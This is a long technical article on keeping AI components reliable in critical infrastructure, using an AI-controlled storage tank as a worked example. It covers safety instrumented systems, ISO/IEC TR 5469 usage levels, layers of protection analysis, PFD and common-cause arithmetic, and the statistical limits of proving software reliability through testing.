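# Making AI components reliable in critical infrastructure: typed interfaces, runtime monitors, observability and layered protection

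## How plants are controlled and where AI enters

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, water works, chemical plants, pipelines and communication networks. Computers have run these systems for decades, mostly with fixed programs that engineers write and test in advance. Operators are now adding AI components, meaning learned models, or software built around them, that predict, advise or act within the larger system. *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, by the non-profit OpenMined, lists uses that range from dashboards and real-time load management to, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a bank, where a failing model may send someone a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failing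 control system may cut off power or water.

Testing cannot cover every input that a learned model may meet, so designers have to expect some wrong outputs and arrange the rest of the system so that these do little harm. They can restrict what the AI component sends and receives, check its actions as it runs, or measure enough to notice when it or the plant goes wrong. Long before AI, industrial engineers dealt with faulty controllers by adding layers of independent safeguards, which are the natural standard of comparison for these methods. Understanding the methods requires some knowledge of how a plant runs without AI.

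### The control loop

Operational technology means the computers, networks and devices that measure and control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US standards agency NIST divides into three parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares that value with a set point, the value the operator wants, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command and changes the process. The sensor then measures the change and the cycle repeats, every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

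Loops can also nest, so that the output of a slow loop becomes the set point of a faster one below it. An AI component that only chooses set points can therefore cause harm without directly operating a valve, because the loop below will drive the plant to a bad set point as readily as to a good one.

A storage tank is about the simplest case in which a controller can do real damage. Liquid enters through one inlet valve, at no more than 0.5 cubic metres per second. The tank has a cross-section of 100 square metres and overflows when the level reaches 12.00 m. A gauge reads the level to within 0.05 m. Every 10 seconds the controller, here an AI component, takes the latest reading and chooses the inflow. An ordinary plant would use a few lines of fixed logic for this job. The inlet valve takes 60 seconds to go from fully open to shut, and the inflow falls at a constant rate to zero as it closes.

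These figures determine how quickly a mistake can cause a spill. With the valve fully open and nothing leaving the tank, the level rises by 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 m per second, or 0.30 m a minute and 0.05 m between decisions. While the valve closes from fully open, another ½ × 0.5 × 60 = 15 cubic metres flows in, enough to raise the level by 0.15 m. If the AI keeps the valve fully open until the true level is 11.90 m, the tank will overflow no matter what the AI commands next.

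### From field devices to business systems

A real plant has hundreds of such loops, and people need to supervise them. In small installations, a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that repeats a fixed control program, may handle most of the control alone. A refinery or treatment works usually has a distributed control system, which coordinates the local controllers at one site. Where equipment is spread across a region, as with a pipeline or a grid, operators use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from remote stations and sends commands back.

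The widely accepted Purdue model sorts all this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other national agencies, lists AI uses by level. The table condenses that list and adds the tank.

| Level | Equipment | On the tank | AI uses listed by CISA |
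|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Gauge, inlet valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that chooses the inflow | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing, holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of level readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
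| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders and billing | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of plant and office data |

An error at level 1 can move a valve within seconds, while an error at level 5 usually wastes money or time before it has any physical effect. The levels were easier to keep apart in older plants, which ran isolated networks with their own protocols. NIST notes that ordinary computers and network links have added new functions and removed much of that isolation.

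### Why shutdown stands apart from control

The basic control system keeps a process at its desired values. Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. This second system acts only when the process crosses a limit, and then it brings the plant to a safe state. Engineers call this action a trip.

If the tank's gauge sticks at 9 m, the controller goes on filling. A trip that reads the same gauge also receives 9 m, so the tank overflows even though both systems are working as designed. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several components from one shared cause, and it is the main reason for separating the two systems. The gauge is the most obvious thing they can share, but the British safety regulator HSE, in *Control systems*, also lists power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff. It recommends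 diverse technology where two programmable systems protect against the same hazard. HSE distinguishes trips from interlocks, which block a dangerous control action before it happens, whether an operator or the control system gives the command. An interlock that keeps the inlet valve closed on a full tank works regardless of what kind of controller sent the command to open it.

Designers originally left an air gap between the control and safety systems, so that nothing connected them. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group named after the main functional safety standard, reported that integrated designs were increasingly common, though few systems fully combined control and safety. Some combined designs run both functions in the same logic unit and keep them apart with separate processors, diverse software and logical partitions. An AI component attached to the control side of such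 a unit is closer to the safety logic than it would be in an older plant, and the argument that the safety system is independent must also cover those partitions.

### Safety, reliability and availability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) lists safety, reliability and availability as separate attributes of a dependable system. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", a definition that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes from the standard IEC 61508. Reliability is the ability to keep working correctly for a stated time. Availability is readiness to work when needed.

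These goals can conflict. A tank with its inlet valve welded shut will never overflow, but it is also useless. The word "availability" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. HSE uses it for a protective system being ready when a demand comes, while NIST uses it for the process continuing to run. An oversensitive trip that shuts down the process at every small change in the gauge reading provides high availability in HSE's sense but low availability in NIST's.

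A chemical plant usually has a safe stopped state, which operators reach by isolating the vessels, removing the power and waiting. But some processes also need emergency cooling or an injected inhibitor to stay safe, and those measures depend on electricity and water supplies that may have failed in the same event that caused the shutdown.

Stopping a grid or a water supply is itself harmful. NIST gives the example of a fault in the microwave network that carries a grid's control signals. Operators can no longer monitor the system, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that stops refineries, water treatment and sewage pumping. If the tank holds solvent for a factory, shutting the inlet ends the danger and loses some production. If it feeds a town that draws 0.5 cubic metres per second, shutting the inlet on a full tank leaves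 40 minutes of water. Stopping when in doubt therefore suits the solvent tank, but a safeguard for the town's tank has to keep some service going. For such cases, NIST recommends graceful degradation, from full automation to closer involvement of the operators and finally to manual control.

### Three kinds of AI component

An advisory predictive model turns measurements into a forecast or a warning, and a person decides how to act on the plant. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes one for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. Existing sensors show only the present concentration, and a full simulation of the gas flow takes hours. The system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, then forecasts within seconds how the cloud will spread, with confidence bounds. Its mean error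 was 0.052 grams per second for the leak rate and about 0.018 for the concentration, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. The test data came from releases in an open-ended channel, so the accuracy inside a real ship's tank room is unknown. A conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves when the concentration reaches the flammability limit, regardless of the forecast.

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, and they are the most established use of AI in operational technology. Utilities use AI to spot anomalies in the grid and to balance loads, according to *AI in Critical Infrastructure* in the trade outlet HSToday. "Load balancing" can mean either producing a forecast that a dispatcher reads or sending a command straight to a switch.

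When a model's commands take effect without a person reviewing each one, the model is a learned controller, such as the AI on the tank. It sets either an actuator position or the set point of a lower loop. A learned controller belongs at level 1 or 2, and its errors reach the process at the speed of the loop, which on the tank means one decision every ten seconds.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as querying an archive, writing a program and installing it. In 2026 such agents work mainly in business systems at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Engineers also use language models as assistants for writing control programs. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an agent run the whole engineering cycle. In its bench demonstration, an agent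 received a written description of a sorting line, wrote the control program and deployed it on a small computer without further human help. Three coloured lights represented the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm.

Liu and colleagues stress that deterministic logic still controls the actuators, since the agent writes the program and does not steer the machine. This is a safeguard because engineers can inspect and test a fixed program before it runs. It was weaker in their second test, where the program chose the storage place using a learned vision model's identification of the product, which could be wrong. The safeguard is also lost if the agent deploys the program itself, because nobody can then inspect it beforehand.

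### How far existing safety methods apply

The most detailed attempt to sort these cases is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted without changes. It assigns a level to each use of AI, based on how that use relates to the safety function, the action that achieves or maintains a safe state. This section adds the tank examples to illustrate the report's definitions.

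| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A learned model decides when to trip the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide automatically | A learned model diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the trip logic |
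| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The AI that chooses the inflow |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A sealed-off model that forecasts next month's deliveries |

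A separate scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear formula with hand-chosen parameters. Those standards only partly cover class II, but additional methods can cover the rest. Class III is AI for which no such methods are known. One product can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that a neural network runs on may belong to class I while the trained network belongs to class II or III.

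The two scales together determine whether existing methods are sufficient. At levels A1 to C, existing methods suffice for class I, class II needs additional requirements, and class III has no accepted route to sufficient risk reduction. At level D, existing methods suffice for every class, and this is the only level at which the scheme allows the model to keep learning during operation.

The distinction between levels C and D therefore matters a great deal. Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen forecaster at level D because the emergency shutdown is independent of it, but level C looks like the safer classification. The forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown, and the technical report's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The forecaster and the shutdown also read the same sensors. The AI on the tank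 is more clearly at level C, since each of its overfilling errors requires the trip to act.

In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational-safety body KAN raised two objections to the report while it was still a draft. First, the classes depend on whether a technology fits existing standards, not on the technology's features, even though the report was written because those standards didn't cover AI. Second, the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. Both objections still apply to the published definitions. An AI-driven trip, for example, has usage level A1 whether the tank holds water or petrol. The scheme sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function, so a separate hazard analysis has to assess the danger.

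### Three design measures and an older practice

A typed interface is a connection that accepts only messages of a declared form. For a tank, it might accept only an inflow between 0 and 0.5 cubic metres per second, computed from a reading less than 10 seconds old. Designers can add a contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A command can still be wrong even if it has the right form. For example, the interface would accept an inflow of 0.5 when the tank is almost full.

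A runtime monitor checks the plant or the AI component during operation and can raise an alarm or intervene. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor corrects or replaces an untrusted controller's output before the plant becomes unsafe. It often hands control to a fallback controller that is simpler than the AI and verified in advance. For the solvent tank, the fallback can be to close the inlet valve. Because the valve is slow, the monitor has to act while the level still looks safe.

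Observability is how well engineers can work out the internal state of a plant or program from its measurements and records. If a tank has only one gauge, a steady reading of 9 m may mean that the level is steady or that the gauge is stuck. A flow meter on the inlet would help engineers tell which. The equivalent for the AI component is a record of its inputs, its outputs and the model version that was running. A person or device must still act on the measurements to prevent an overflow.

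In layered protection, the older practice, engineers assume that the controller will sometimes fail. They place independent protection layers behind it, each able to stop the accident regardless of what started it or whether the other safeguards work. Around the tank, these might be a high-level alarm with an operator who responds, a separate trip, and a wall to contain a spill. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probabilities of the layers. This method is attractive for AI because engineers can use it without understanding why the controller fails. They still need an estimate of how often it fails and good grounds for believing that the layers will not fail together.

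## The arithmetic of protection layers

Companies that run hazardous plants developed layers of protection analysis in the 1990s as a quick way to estimate risks to about the nearest power of ten. In 2001, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published the book that set out the method.

The analysis covers one cause and one consequence at a time. The analyst picks a consequence, such as an overflowing tank, then identifies an event that could lead to it and estimates how often that event happens. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers, each with its PFD, the chance that it fails when needed. Multiplying the event's frequency by the PFDs gives the frequency of the accident. If that is higher than the company or the regulator will tolerate, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

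Suppose that the tank's controller begins an overfill 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A high-level alarm, counting the operator who has to respond to it, fails 1 time in 10. A separate high-level trip fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of overflows is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that every one of these overfills begins with a stuck gauge, and that the alarm reads the same gauge. The alarm then never sounds, so its PFD in this scenario is 1, however well it works on other days:

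0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or 1 in 1,000 years.

If only half the overfills begin with the gauge, the alarm can still be credited as protection against the other half. The two causes then contribute 0.0005 and 0.00005 overflows a year, which together make about 1 overflow in 1,800 years. Analysts therefore work out each cause separately and add the results.

For equipment, the starting frequency is a failure rate. For a human task, it is the number of times a year the task is done, multiplied by the chance of a mistake each time. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance from the Process Safety Leadership Group that followed the Buncefield overfill, gives the example of a weekly task with a 1% chance of error, which starts 0.52 accident sequences a year. On the guidance's risk matrix, if every overflow of the tank killed someone, a frequency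 of 1 in 10,000 years would be at the upper edge of the tolerable range, and tolerable only if the company had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. A frequency of 1 in 1,000 years would be outside the matrix.

### Which safeguards count

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if each layer could have stopped the accident alone. The Process Safety Leadership Group requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

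An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and does it in time. A high-level sensor with nobody assigned to respond is only part of a layer and earns no credit. In the example tank, the level can rise 0.30 m a minute. If the inflow stops five minutes after the alarm, including the minute the valve takes to close, the level rises another 1.35 m. An alarm set at 11 m would therefore come too late, even if the operator made no mistakes.

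In the simplest form of the analysis, a layer gets no credit if it shares any sensor, valve or person with the initiating event or with another layer. Analysts may argue for "sufficient" independence instead, but they must then examine how each shared part can fail. An operator whose mistake began the overfill gets no credit for answering the alarm, unless a specialist analysis supports it. A second person doesn't help if both rely on the same wrong information. For example, an operator who supervises the AI from a screen that shows the controller's gauge provides no protection if that gauge sticks.

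A layer is auditable if the plant can test it, keep records and notice when its performance declines. CCPS also lists access security and management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer. These two matter more when a layer contains a learned model, because retraining can change the layer's behaviour without changing the cabinet, the wiring or the name on the drawing. Test records from the old version do not automatically apply to the retrained one.

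### From failure rates to safety integrity levels

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, grades safety functions by their average PFD. The bands below come from the first edition, IEC (2003).

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
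| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The tank's trip, at 0.01, is at the better end of SIL 1. If the alarm loses its credit and the target remains 1 overflow in 10,000 years, the trip has to improve to 0.001, the better end of SIL 2. Companies often use the analysis this way, working back from a tolerable frequency to the SIL that the trip must reach. IEC advises avoiding reliance on SIL 4 where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

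A PFD for a trip depends mainly on failures that nobody can see. A high-level switch may sit unused for years, and if it fails in a way that would prevent a trip, the plant runs on as before until the next test or the next real demand. Call the rate of these dangerous undetected failures λ and the time between tests τ. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, assume that the rate is constant and that each test restores the device to as good as new. At time t after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises almost in a straight line from zero to λτ, so its average over the interval is

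PFD = λτ / 2.

For a device with 2 failures per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), λτ is 0.0175 and the PFD is 0.0088. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that such a device would go through about 56 yearly tests before one found it had failed, so a plant with 25 of them would find a failure roughly every second year.

The test also has to be thorough. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* adds a term for failures that the regular test cannot find, which stay hidden until someone replaces the device. If the yearly test misses 10% of dangerous failures and the device stays in service for ten years, its PFD is

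0.9 × 0.0175 / 2 + 0.1 × 0.175 / 2 = 0.0166.

That is nearly twice the earlier figure, and it moves the device from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

A designer who wants a better figure can install two devices, either of which can trip the inlet. Both have failed by time t with probability (λt)², if their failures are unrelated. The average of this over the interval is (λτ)² / 3, or 0.0001, about 86 times better than one device. But two gauges on one tank share the liquid, the weather, the manufacturer and the technician who calibrates them. The usual correction, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each device's failures disables both at once:

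PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

If 10% of failures have shared causes, the PFD is 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096. Duplication then improves the PFD by a factor of only about 9, and shared causes account for over nine-tenths of the remaining PFD. Duplication cannot improve the PFD by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the two devices are.

The value of β used to rest largely on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed a β of 15% for process transmitters, which include level gauges, up from 6% in a 2013 handbook, and 12% for shutdown valves, up from 5%. The numbers varied a lot between installations, so 15% is only a starting point for a particular plant. The table shows how the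 change affects the pair, and which SIL band each figure would reach if the devices were the whole function.

| Arrangement | PFD | Gain over one device | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.0088 | 1 | SIL 2 |
| Pair, no shared failures | 0.0001 | 86 | SIL 3 |
| Pair, 6% shared | 0.0006 | 14 | SIL 3 |
| Pair, 10% shared | 0.001 | 9 | SIL 3 |
| Pair, 15% shared | 0.0014 | 6 | SIL 2 |

A complete trip also needs logic and a valve, and when the PFDs are small, they add to the sensor's. In an example with invented figures, the Process Safety Leadership Group duplicates the sensor and the valve but keeps a single logic unit with a PFD of 0.0007. The total falls from 0.0038 to 0.0011, but more spending on sensors could not bring it below the logic unit's 0.0007. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that include repair time and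 the failures that a device detects in itself.

### The limit on ordinary control systems

A company may count its basic control system as a protection layer in some scenarios. If that system does not itself conform to IEC 61511, the standard limits the risk reduction the company can claim for it. The first edition required the claimed risk reduction to be below 10 (clause 9.4.2). The limit is now "less than or equal to 10" (clause 9.3.2), according to Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president has worked on the standard's committees. The company therefore cannot claim a PFD below 0.1 for such a layer.

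Under a companion rule, clause 8.2.2, an analyst who counts the control system as a cause of accidents may not assume fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is 0.088 a year, or about one in 11 years. The Process Safety Leadership Group explains that small changes to an ordinary control system may not receive the scrutiny that a safety system gets. The group applies the limit to the whole arrangement of gauge, controller, operator and valve, even where past performance looks better. If past performance is worse than the limit, the analyst must use the actual failure rate.

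The starting frequency of 0.1 a year for the AI on the tank is therefore close to the lowest the standard allows. Even if tests suggested one overfill in a thousand years, the calculation would not change. The rationale for the limit suits learned models well, although the limit was not written for them, since operators may update a model far more often than they replace a controller.

Suppose the plant adds an AI alarm, a learned model that recognises abnormal filling and alerts the operator. Even if the model catches 99 faults in 100 during trials, the layer's PFD in the analysis is at best 0.1, because it includes a person who has to notice, diagnose, plan and act. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same threshold for any alarm. The alarm and its operator form a low-integrity function if they reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. Above that, they count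 as a safety instrumented system and must meet IEC 61511. The Process Safety Leadership Group would not accept SIL 2 or higher for any function that depends on an operator's response.

An AI alarm may also get no credit as a protection layer. If it reads only the controller's gauge, it gets no credit against a stuck gauge. It could detect that fault by comparing the gauge with a flow meter, but the Group does not count existing software that looks for stuck gauges as a layer, because it typically relies on the operator who already has to stop the filling. Such software can help justify the reliability claimed for normal control, but in the tank example that claim is already near its limit. The alarm may therefore prevent real overfills without changing the calculated risk.

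A designer also cannot add up many small credits. Under clause 9.3.4, as Kenexis explains it, only one layer in the control system counts when that system caused the problem, and at most two count when something else did. If the AI begins the overfill, the plant can claim either an alarm or an automatic fill-stop in the same control system, but not both. Kenexis bases this on fault-tree calculations in which two functions that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third cannot raise that to 1,000. The functions must have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition also calls for further analysis when instruments of all kinds must together reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more.

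A backup controller that waits to take over does not count as independent, because it shares firmware and undetected faults with the main one. A second copy of the same learned model is even less independent. The two copies will normally make the same mistake on the same data, so β is close to 1 and the formula for a pair gives about the same PFD as a single device.

### When the AI is the source of demands

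One objection to these calculations is that they need a known rate of demands and unrelated failures, and an AI may provide neither. The rate is hard to obtain even in principle, because it is not simply the error rate per decision multiplied by the number of decisions. The AI on the tank makes about 3.15 million decisions a year, so 0.1 overfills a year is one overfill per 31 million decisions, but this does not mean that one decision in 31 million is wrong. A single wrong command raises the level by at most 0.05 m, so unless the tank is nearly full, an overfill takes a run of wrong commands. Errors are likely to come in runs, because the input that caused one error is often still there ten seconds later, when the AI makes its next decision.

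If the AI begins an overfill every month, the original two layers give 12 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.012 overflows a year, or 1 in 83 years. The method becomes less reliable when demands are this frequent, and Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the average PFD only for demands that come less than once a year. IEC grades functions in continuous use by dangerous failures per hour, and on that scale the device with 2 failures per million hours is SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD can then overestimate the number of overflows. With monthly demands and no alarm, it gives about one overflow every 10 years from that device. But the device fails only once in 57 years on average, and each failure can cause only one overflow if the plant repairs the device afterwards.

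Clustered demands affect operators more than trips. A tested device is most likely to have failed just before its next test, when the probability is λτ, twice the average. A burst of demands at that moment therefore only doubles the risk from a single device, as long as the burst and the failure have unrelated causes. An operator who has already dealt with five false alarms that morning may not treat the sixth alarm as real, and a PFD of 0.1 would be optimistic for that person.

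Shared causes are much the most serious part of the objection. Suppose that 1% of the AI's overfills come from a fault that also disables the trip, such as a corrupted level signal that both systems use. The trip's effective PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and overflows become twice as frequent. The same 1% overlap with the alarm would raise its PFD only from 0.1 to 0.109. If the fault disables both layers together, the frequency becomes

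0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0011 a year, or 1 in 910 years.

A fault in one out of a hundred overfills has made overflows eleven times as frequent. The more reliable a layer is meant to be, the less it can overlap with other layers, so independence matters most for the trip.

IEC already warns that control and protection equipment can fail from a single cause, and notes that analysts may not be able to recognise the problem until the safety system has been designed in detail. AI adds new ways for control and protection to share a cause of failure. A model may adjust the level reading before other systems receive it, or schedule the trip's tests. A language-model agent may have access to the engineering software that sets the trip level. Kenexis reports that the standard's list of things to check for independence includes programming networks, engineering tools and bypass tools.

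Defenders of layered protection can reply that engineers do not need to know how the AI works to assess a truly separate trip. If the trip has its own gauge, logic and valve, and the AI has no way to change its settings, its PFD depends only on its own failure rate, its tests and shared causes of failure. The AI also cannot upset the trip's timing, because the inlet cannot pass more than 0.5 cubic metres per second whatever the command.

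This reply is right about the AI's inner workings, but the AI's failure rate still matters. The example here uses the duplicated device with a 10% shared portion and assumes for simplicity that the trip's logic and valve never fail. If the AI tries to overfill the tank all the time, the tank overflows whenever both devices have failed, about once in 500 years. That figure requires no evidence about the AI, though the trip would shut the inlet so often that the tank would be of little use. If the AI begins an overfill only 0.1 times a year, the same trip gives 0.1 × 0.00096 overflows a year, or about one in 10,400 years, without any alarm. The roughly twentyfold difference depends entirely on a claim about how often the AI fails, and the plant needs evidence for that claim.

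## What testing can and cannot show about reliability

A long run without an overfill is the most direct evidence that the AI on the tank rarely causes one. The length of run needed depends on the failure rate the plant's operators want to claim and how sure they want to be.

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time it has to act, independently of other occasions. Its chance of surviving n occasions is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is 3.0, which means after 3/p occasions. When a device survives that many, engineers therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p. The same rule works for a failure rate per hour and hours of operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

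| Claim | Failure-free operation for 95% confidence | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| PFD of 1 in 100 | 300 demands | Depends on how often demands come |
| 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years on one unit, four months on ten |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years on one unit, 340 on a thousand |

The tank's trip has a claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 100. Real demands come once every ten years, so collecting 300 would take 3,000 years, and staff have to create them instead. Supporting the AI's claimed rate of 0.1 overfills a year takes 30 years without an overfill on one tank, or three years on ten identical tanks. If one overfill happens and the plant keeps the same AI, the total observation time required rises to about 47 years on one tank.

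### Very high reliability

Aircraft designers need much lower failure rates than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met that requirement, a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

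Even if testers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take hundreds of thousands of years.

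Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

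They also showed that the conclusions engineers can draw from a test depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this rule to calculate that a rate of one failure in a billion hours would require about 115,000 years of testing. This is lower than the figure in the table because even odds are a weaker requirement than 95% confidence.

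Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they already have grounds for confidence in a system before testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, starting from 95% confidence that a system contains no faults, n hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. But that starting confidence comes from understanding how the design works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned models, so the AI on the tank cannot rely on it to reduce the testing required.

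Faster computers weaken part of the 1993 argument. If a simulator needs 0.1 seconds for each of the tank's ten-second decisions, one machine covers 30 years in about 110 days, and 10,000 machines cover 340,000 years in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The tests are then limited by doubts about the simulator and the program that judges each result. A simulator in which the gauge never sticks provides no evidence about stuck gauges, no matter how many machines run it.

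A plant with good protection layers can avoid most of this difficulty, because it only needs an AI that starts no more than 0.1 overfills a year, rather than one that fails once in a billion hours. Testing can support a claim that the AI meets this limit if the test conditions match those in service.

### New versions and new conditions

Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for using past operation as evidence. Each trial must be independent of earlier ones, the record must include every failure, and future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that is switched on by an unusual combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the old record contains no sign of the problem. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did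 not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

In the tank example, each decision can't count as a trial under the first condition, because the AI's errors come in runs. If the plant fills the tank in batches and resets the controller's memory before each one, a whole fill can count as one trial. A language-model agent that carries notes from one task to the next would break this condition. Fills that an operator stopped in time also have to be recorded as AI failures, even though nothing spilled.

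A literal reading of "identical" would disqualify nearly every service record, but how much a difference matters depends on the reliability being claimed. If 1 fill in 1,000 is of a kind not seen in testing, and the AI fails on every such fill, its failure probability rises by at most 0.001. That increase is small compared with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100, but it is 100 times a claimed probability of 1 in 100,000.

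Retraining changes the AI itself. Even for an ordinary software repair, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule out a new and worse fault except another long run without failure. Retraining may alter every parameter in the model, so engineers can't point to the changed lines as a programmer can after a repair. If the plant retrains the AI every three months, it needs 120 identical tanks to collect 30 tank-years of evidence on each version before replacing it.

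The record of earlier versions gives some evidence about the developer's methods. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other knowledge, the expected chance of success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten versions in a row met their target, the eleventh has a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, of doing the same. That is encouraging, but an 8% chance of missing the target is a large doubt for a safety claim.

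### Independent programs that fail together

Because testing a single program has limits, engineers have long hoped to combine several. If two programs each fail 1 time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together only 1 time in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

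Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random tests and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

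If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

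Programs can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of fills are hard, and that each of two controllers fails on 10% of the hard fills and none of the easy ones. Each has a PFD of 0.001. Even if their failures on any given hard fill are unrelated, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all fills, which is 100 times the product of their PFDs. The general formula, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give it, is

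PFD of the pair = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ is a controller's chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the two find the same demands difficult.

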